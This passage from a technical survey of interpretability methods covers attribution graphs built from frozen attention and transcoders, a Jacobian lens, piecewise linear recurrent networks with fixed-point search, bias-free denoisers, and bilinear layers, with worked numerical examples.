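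In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed freezing attention weights and normalisation factors for this purpose. They reported that the resulting shares predicted the effect of adding or removing parts of the input better than ordinary gradient times input did. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, which also passes relevance through the softmax and divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. For the gated unit, equal division gives the third row of the table. Achtibat and colleagues reported more faithful attributions than earlier methods for Llama 2 and several other transformers.

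Such tests are stronger evidence than a correct sum because they involve interventions. But they mostly evaluate a ranking of input tokens, and different accounts of the intermediate steps can produce the same ranking.

### From frozen maps to attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use freezing to trace intermediate steps as well. They study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model. Like Golden, they freeze attention weights and normalisation factors, but replace the feedforward layers with transcoders instead of freezing their gates.

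A transcoder is a wide network trained to predict a feedforward layer's output from its input while keeping most of its units at zero. Its units, which researchers call features, often respond to a recognisable concept. The features of layer l have the activations

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc x_l)

where x_l is the token's vector at that layer. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the feedforward outputs of their own layer and all later ones. The largest has 10 million features for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active per token, and 30 million for Haiku, with an average of 235 active.

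When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all the feedforward layers at once, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest predictions. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the difference between each feedforward layer's true output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant error term. With these error terms and with attention and normalisation frozen, the local replacement model reproduces all the original model's outputs on that prompt exactly.

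JumpReLU is the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model, so for one prompt the model is a piecewise linear network with jumps. The input to each feature's threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token vectors and error terms. For example, if two earlier features have activations of 2 and 1 and connect to a later feature with weights of 0.8 and -0.3, and an error term adds 0.1, the later feature receives 1.6 - 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the predicted token.

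*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already built strictly linear graphs of this kind for GPT-2 Small by inserting two modules. Its graphs cover bracket matching, repeating earlier sequences, and identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. These lead to features that promote "DAG". This account is much more specific than a list of shares for the words in the prompt.

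Before pruning, a graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group related features by hand.

### Testing the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues warn that the local replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original model, even though the two models' outputs match exactly. So they change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

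For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku shows one path that computes the last digit and other paths that estimate the size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size estimate stayed mostly intact, while the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning. The experiment is better evidence for separate paths than for any exact rule for combining them.

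Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are responsible, because the original model rescales a vector after a change and the replacement model does not.

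Several choices made these tests easier to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked the direction of the effect, and selected the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also kept attention fixed at its original values during the interventions. The experiments can therefore confirm effects that don't depend on changes in attention, but they cannot show how much of the model's normal response the graph leaves out.

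The error terms leave another gap, because they enter the graph as nodes without inputs and so can't be traced back to their causes. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and 39% from error terms. With ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, the tokens' share was 37%. Some graphs consist mostly of error terms. When Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the origin of the refusal could not be traced.

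Cross-layer features can also hide steps. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a graph built with ordinary transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer version combines them into features in the first layer. This shorter graph is easier to read, but if features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other in the original model, the graph doesn't show that interaction.

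Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

Freezing attention shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that attention selects that token because it follows an earlier "Aunt". Golden's matrices have the same gap, since the attention weights enter them as constants.

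The gap can be more serious when the task is to choose among options. Asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chooses option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to features for the option's letter but omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct. A separate investigation found three features active on correct options, and interventions showed that they mattered. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

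The attention score is the product of the query and the key, so if we write each as a sum of feature contributions, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. In the example with Aunt Sally, a large term might pair "this word is Aunt" in the query with "the previous word was Aunt" in the key. With 100 features at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs for every attention head. The softmax then turns the scores into weights, so a complete list of pairs explains the scores exactly but the weights only indirectly.

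*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. The graphs then include how attention patterns are computed, which is left out when attention is frozen, but they also gain many connections and were already difficult to read.

### Averaging slopes instead of freezing factors

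Researchers at Anthropic took a different approach in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens uses the model's true slopes, by default including changes in attention, and averages them over many prompts. For a layer l, the matrix is

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t

where h_l,t is the vector of token t at layer l and h_final,t' is the final vector of the same token or a later one. The average runs over token positions and 1,000 text sequences. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by J_l, normalise the result and convert it into scores for every token in the dictionary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the vector tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later.

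Because this map is an average over prompts, it is not exact for any particular one. A single Jacobian mixes a vector's general effect with its use in one context, and averaging is meant to isolate the general effect. The average will be least representative where the slopes vary most between prompts, which in Skifstad and colleagues' measurements was in the middle layers.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy an unrelated sentence while mentally evaluating 3² - 2. At one token in the middle of the sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, "nine" in later ones and then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. In the last few layers, the lens switched to the next piece of the sentence the model was copying.

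The researchers also used the lens to choose interventions. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. After they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby. Such swaps put the intended item among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

Some success was expected, because the lens directions are defined by their average effect on outputs. In a more demanding test, the researchers split independently obtained concept vectors into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance. Yet when the researchers scaled both changes to the same size, the first part brought the intended item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

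They then compared the Jacobian lens with two older methods. The logit lens decodes a layer's vector as if it came from the final layer, and the tuned lens adds a map trained to predict the model's output. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. But on questions with an unstated intermediate answer, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for that answer changed the output about twice as much as removing the other methods' directions. A map can therefore be better at identifying the directions the model uses even if it is worse at reproducing the output.

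The main results also held when the researchers froze attention before averaging, and freezing sometimes strengthened the effect of interventions. Freezing can therefore help find influential directions, even though it doesn't explain the attention pattern. The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black".

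## Does building a network to be piecewise linear make it easier to explain?

Freezing parts of a trained model gives linear maps that hold for one prompt. Researchers can also choose an architecture for its mathematical form before training, or change a trained network and retrain it. These two approaches have worked best for recurrent models of physical and biological systems, and have also been useful for image denoisers. They have helped less with language models so far.

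### Recurrent networks whose behaviour we can solve for

Neuroscientists often have measurements of a system, such as a voltage recorded over time, but no equation for it. They can train a recurrent network to produce similar measurements and then study the network instead. They mostly want to know whether the system settles down, repeats itself or is chaotic in the long run. A chaotic system never repeats, and it magnifies tiny differences between starting points.

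A piecewise linear recurrent network has a state z, a vector of M numbers, and updates it at each step by the rule

z' = Az + W·ReLU(z) + h

where A is a diagonal matrix, W holds the connections between units and h is a constant vector. Each ReLU acts directly on one coordinate of the state, so the boundaries are flat and lie where a coordinate is zero. Inside a region the update is z' = (A + WD)z + h, where D is the diagonal matrix of ones and zeros from the first section.

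A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Within a region we can find it by solving a linear equation:

z* = (I - A - WD)^(-1) h

This works whenever the inverse exists. The solution is a real fixed point only if its signs match the pattern D. Otherwise it lies outside the region whose formula produced it, and *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, by Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), calls it virtual. The eigenvalues of A + WD, the factors by which the matrix stretches certain directions, determine whether the fixed point is stable. If they are all smaller than 1 in absolute value, small deviations from the fixed point die out.

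A single unit with A = 0.5, W = -2 and h = 1 updates z to 0.5·z + 1 when z is negative or zero, and to -1.5·z + 1 when z is positive. The first formula has a fixed point at 2, which is virtual because that formula doesn't apply to positive z. The second has a fixed point at 0.4, which is real because 0.4 is positive. This fixed point is unstable because the slope there is -1.5, so a small deviation changes sign and grows by half at every step.

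To find where the state goes instead, we can look for a cycle that alternates between the two regions. A positive state p becomes -1.5·p + 1 and then -0.75·p + 1.5. This equals p when p is 6/7, and the other state in the cycle is -2/7, which is negative as required. Each round multiplies any deviation from the cycle by -0.75, so the cycle is stable. The state ends up in this cycle unless it lands exactly on 0.4.

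We can also work out what would happen with a different weight W. The cycle stays stable as long as 0.5·(0.5 + W) is above -1, so W must be above -2.5. At W = -3, the fixed point and the cycle are both unstable, but a state that enters the range from -1.5 to 1 stays there and moves chaotically. For a network with smooth units, researchers usually have to search for fixed points numerically and get only approximate answers.

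### Searching through many regions

With M units there are 2^M regions, and a cycle of k steps could pass through about 2^(Mk) combinations of them. Eisenmann and colleagues use a search algorithm called SCYFI to avoid trying them all. It picks an activation pattern, solves the equation for that pattern, and checks whether the signs of the solution match it. If they don't, the solution is virtual, and the algorithm tries the solution's own pattern next. In the one-unit example, starting with "off" gives 2, which is positive, so the algorithm tries "on" next and finds the real fixed point, 0.4.

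In networks with two units, the number of combinations SCYFI had to try grew about linearly with the length of the cycle. In tests with a single known fixed point, it grew polynomially or more slowly with the number of units for reasonable eigenvalues. Eisenmann and colleagues prove fast convergence only under certain conditions on the weights. With enough random restarts, SCYFI will almost surely find every cycle of a given length, but a finite search that finds no cycle does not prove that none exists.

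Researchers applied the SCYFI algorithm to a network trained on the voltage of a rodent's cortical neuron. The network had 6 state variables, 20 hidden units and 2^20 linear regions. SCYFI found a stable cycle of 39 steps that corresponds to the neuron's spiking. The cycle describes the spiking much more briefly than a list of about a million linear maps, one for each region, and the researchers could compute it exactly because the network is linear within each region.

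The method also explained a sudden jump in the training error. In the one-unit example, the fixed point for positive states is 1/(0.5 - W), which goes to infinity as W rises towards 0.5. Something similar happened in the neuron model. Its output had been close to the recorded voltage, but then diverged to minus infinity. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the training gradient grows without limit when a stable fixed point or cycle disappears in this way.

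### How few ReLU units are enough?

Although SCYFI can search a million regions, no one can read a description of them all. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, therefore apply ReLU to only P of the M units and leave the others linear. This limits the number of regions to 2^P without shrinking the state. They tested the design on two standard chaotic systems, the Lorenz model of atmospheric convection and the Rössler system, and on recordings of a human heart (ECG) and human brain activity (fMRI):

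| Data | ReLU units | Regions used | What the regions do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler | 1 | 2 | An outward spiral, and a half-turn that returns the state to it |
| Lorenz | 2 | 3 | Two outward spirals, and a saddle between them |
| ECG | 2 | 3 | Rising activity, falling activity, and the Q wave of the heartbeat |
| fMRI, one person | 3 | 8 | The two most visited regions cover over half of the data |

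For the Rössler and Lorenz systems, these models closely agree with the simplest piecewise linear versions, which Amaral and colleagues built by hand in 2006. Across 20 training runs, the regions covered nearly the same parts of the motion, and the fixed points were in nearly the same places. In ordinary piecewise linear networks, the regions varied strongly from run to run, so a description of them would partly reflect the random starting weights.

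The sequence of regions that the state visits forms a code, and Brenner and colleagues prove that this code preserves the type of long-run behaviour. The state settles at a fixed point exactly when the code ends in one repeated symbol. It approaches a cycle exactly when the code becomes periodic, as in the one-unit example, where it alternates between on and off. The theorems assume that the state stays bounded and that no local matrix has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1.

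The smallest models, however, reproduce the overall structure of the motion but not its exact shape or timing. It took ten ReLU units to match the shape of the Rössler system almost perfectly. Such a model can still be fairly readable, since in one ten-unit network, 4 of the 45 regions used covered 80% of the data. For fMRI, two ReLU units were too few to capture the long-run activity, and in one experiment the researchers had to reset the model to the data every seven steps. They also point out that there is no established way to tell whether a model of real recordings has reached the minimum.

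The same design can measure how much nonlinearity a task needs. Brenner and Koppe (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, varied P across a range of tasks. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative needed no ReLU units in the recurrent part. The network added up the evidence from emotive words along a single direction, which accounted for 98% of the variance of its state.

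In another task, the network receives a stream of random numbers and has to add the two that are marked. Brenner and Koppe prove that a linear network of this kind cannot do this, but adding one ReLU unit lowered the error by orders of magnitude. With two ReLU units, we can see how the network works, because its state enters a second region only when a marked number arrives. Networks with tanh units had about ten times the error of ReLU networks. In a different task, which required repeating a sequence of eight symbols after a delay of 200 steps, one ReLU unit was often enough, and performance fell as more units were added.

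Other tasks need many more ReLU units. Networks that translated commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into sequences of actions did best with 32 ReLU units out of 128 in both the encoder and the decoder, getting over 99.9% of sequences correct. In a set of 11 cognitive tasks, networks with one to eight ReLU units did best when there were only 20 training examples per task, but fully nonlinear ones did best with 500. Limiting the number of ReLU units to make a network easier to explain can therefore improve its accuracy when data are scarce but reduce it when data are plentiful.

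### Starting large and then removing units

A network with few ReLU units may be able to represent a system and still rarely learn it. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, first calculate the minimum number of units needed. If the linear equation for fixed points has a single solution in each region, each region contains at most one fixed point. A model with Q fixed points then needs at least Q regions, and therefore at least log2(Q) ReLU units, rounded up. For example, a system with five fixed points needs at least three units, because two units allow only four regions.

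They then train a network with ten ReLU units, which is easier, and look for units that they can make linear without merging two regions that contain different fixed points. The smaller network starts from the larger one's weights, and the chosen ReLUs turn gradually into linear units while it retrains. The next table compares this with training a small network directly, on three versions of a chaotic electronic circuit (Chua) and on the Dadras system:

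| System | Fixed points | Minimal model found, direct training | Minimal model found, reduction | Fixed points in the right place after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% | 96% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

The last column shows why it is risky to rely on the count of regions. Most fixed points of the reduced Dadras models are in the wrong place, so a description of those models would be short but largely wrong about the system. The larger networks they came from had also missed some fixed points. The minimal Dadras model also needs a sixth region, which has no fixed point, to guide the motion between the others.

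Simplifying a model can also show that its ReLU units were not doing the important work. DynaMix continues a short time series from a system it has never seen by blending several almost-linear networks. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified it step by step and found that they could make its ReLU units linear. What remained essential was the comparison with the given series. Their final model, DynaBase, finds the point c in the series that is closest to the current state, takes the point c⁺ that follows it, and computes

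z' = αz + βc + (1 - α - β)c⁺

This function is affine on each set of states that share a nearest point, usually with jumps between these sets. A series of 1,000 points gives about 1,000 regions, but two numbers, α and β, describe them all. If both are zero, the model copies the series. If β = -α, the distance to the series never grows when α is between 0 and 1, and the model can be chaotic when α is above 1. Hemmer and colleagues report that DynaBase is highly competitive with far larger models. This shows the simple mechanism is enough for good forecasts, though DynaMix may still use a more complicated one.

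### Image denoisers without biases

If we remove all biases from a ReLU network, and the constants that batch normalisation adds, the offset is zero and the output is exactly Ax, the Jacobian times the input. Doubling the input then doubles the output, because every unit's sum doubles without changing sign.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) credits this scaling argument to Mohan and colleagues, who introduced bias-free networks for denoising in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019). Any differentiable function with this scaling property equals its Jacobian times its input. If the function is also piecewise linear, its Jacobian is constant within each region.

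A denoiser turns a noisy image into a clean one of the same size. Each row of A shows how the network averages the noisy pixels to produce one clean pixel. The singular vectors of A, the input and output directions from the previous section, are also images, so we can look at them.

For example, a bias-free ReLU network could denoise images of two pixels with positive brightness by keeping their mean m and shrinking their difference d = x1 - x2 to

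e = ReLU(d - 0.4·m) - ReLU(-d - 0.4·m)

The cleaned pixels are m + e/2 and m - e/2. Two images with the same mean then get different local maps:

| Noisy image | Rows of A | Singular values | Cleaned image |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 0 | (1, 1) |
| (1.8, 0.2) | (0.9, -0.1) and (0.1, 1.1) | 1.1 and 0.9 | (1.6, 0.4) |

In the first image, the network removes the small difference as noise and keeps only the direction (1, 1). It keeps both directions in the second image because it preserves the large difference as an edge.

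Mohan and colleagues found similar behaviour in trained networks. Most singular values were close to zero, and the singular vectors with large values showed features of the image. The network thus approximately projects each noisy image onto a small set of patterns that it selects for that image, and it keeps fewer patterns when there is more noise. This connects the network to older, hand-designed denoising methods.

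Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues later examined the Jacobians of bias-free denoisers and found wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image and fill its smooth areas. When the training sets were large enough, networks trained on separate sets of photographs learned nearly the same function, so these patterns are not peculiar to one training set.

Removing the biases barely reduced accuracy at the noise levels used in training. At other noise levels, the networks with biases failed and the bias-free ones continued to work. But removing biases does not necessarily make a classifier easier to explain. When Grabska-Barwińska removed them from ResNet-50, as described in the fifth section, the best explanations she could get did not improve. A classifier outputs a list of scores, so its local matrix has no comparable set of output images to inspect. Even for a denoiser, the singular vectors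 show which patterns the network keeps but not how its layers select them.

### Language models with ReLU

Language models perform nearly as well with ReLU as with the activation functions that replaced it. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) trained versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens with ReLU, SiLU and GELU, and they performed very similarly. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found equivalent final loss for ReLU and SiLU, but slightly higher task accuracy for SiLU.

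Changing the activation after training can also work. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) replaced GELU with ReLU in three trained networks and trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy went from 51.49% to 51.55% in a plain feedforward network, from 94.03% to 93.05% in a ResNet, and from 70.30% to 70.15% in MaxViT-Tiny, an image classifier with attention. The change was easy because training had already pushed most of GELU's inputs below zero, where its output is small. With ReLU, 58% to 74% of the outputs were exactly zero.

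These experiments were about sparsity and speed, so they show what is lost by using ReLU but not whether it makes a model easier to explain. The benefit is probably modest, because the models in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* have gated layers, which ReLU makes piecewise quadratic, and attention is not piecewise linear whatever the activation. ReLU does help somewhat by producing exact zeros, which remove many terms from a sum of contributions.

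### Language models without normalisation

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and their colleagues tested interpretability methods after removing layer normalisation from every size of GPT-2 by fine-tuning. For the largest, GPT-2 XL, the cross-entropy loss rose by only 0.03, or about 3% higher perplexity. The fine-tuning data needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so they expect removing layer normalisation to work for larger models.

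Removing normalisation made direct logit attribution exact. A transformer's final vector is the sum of what its layers have added, and this method multiplies each part of the sum by the output weights to find its contribution to a token's score. With normalisation, the whole sum is divided by a factor that depends on every part. If two parts contribute 3 and 1 and the factor is 2, we would assign them 1.5 and 0.5. But removing the second part might lower the factor to 1.6, and the score would then fall by only 0.125, from 2 to 1.875. Without normalisation, removing a part lowers the score by exactly its contribution.

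This applies only to a part's direct path to the output, not its effects through later layers. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the full effect of changing an activation, did not become significantly more accurate, so the remaining nonlinearities, including attention, are enough to make such estimates unreliable.

Removing normalisation also changed how the model works. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons", which adjust how certain its predictions are, partly by changing the normalisation factor. Baroni and Schaeffer found that these neurons are inactive in the versions without normalisation. Someone who studied only the simplified model would miss a mechanism that the original uses.

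### Bilinear layers as an alternative

Gated layers can become easier to analyse if we drop the activation function instead of replacing it. This leaves a bilinear layer, which computes Wx and Vx and multiplies them entry by entry. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers have advantages for interpretability. Their outputs are quadratic, so they have no linear regions, but a single formula holds for all inputs.

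Any weighted sum of the layer's units can be written as xᵀBx, where B is a symmetric matrix that we can calculate from the weights. Its eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i turn the output into a sum of separate squares:

xᵀBx = λ_1(v_1·x)² + λ_2(v_2·x)² + ...

Take a unit that computes (2·x1 + x2)·(x1 + 2·x2). Its matrix B has rows (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2), with eigenvalues 4.5 and -0.5, and the output equals

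2.25·(x1 + x2)² - 0.25·(x1 - x2)²

At (2, 1) this is 20.25 - 0.25 = 20. The first term alone is within about 1% of the output, so "it squares the sum of the inputs" is a good short description at that point, but a poor one at (1, -1), where the first term is zero and the output is -1. In a ReLU network, we would have to know which region the input is in before we could make any such calculation from the weights.

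Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this decomposition to toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They found that a few interpretable eigenvectors often account for most of a computation, and they report that bilinear layers perform competitively. *Weight-based Decomposition* found that the features became more interpretable with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and with noise added during training.

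The method has limits. Squaring v·x and -v·x gives the same result, so each eigenvector's term has the same value for a pattern and its opposite. The matrix B depends only on the function, so it is the same for the product above and for two separate units that compute the squares. As with squared ReLU, each further layer doubles the degree, so the sum of squares describes only one layer, not the whole model. A language model with bilinear layers also has attention, and usually normalisation, which need separate explanations.
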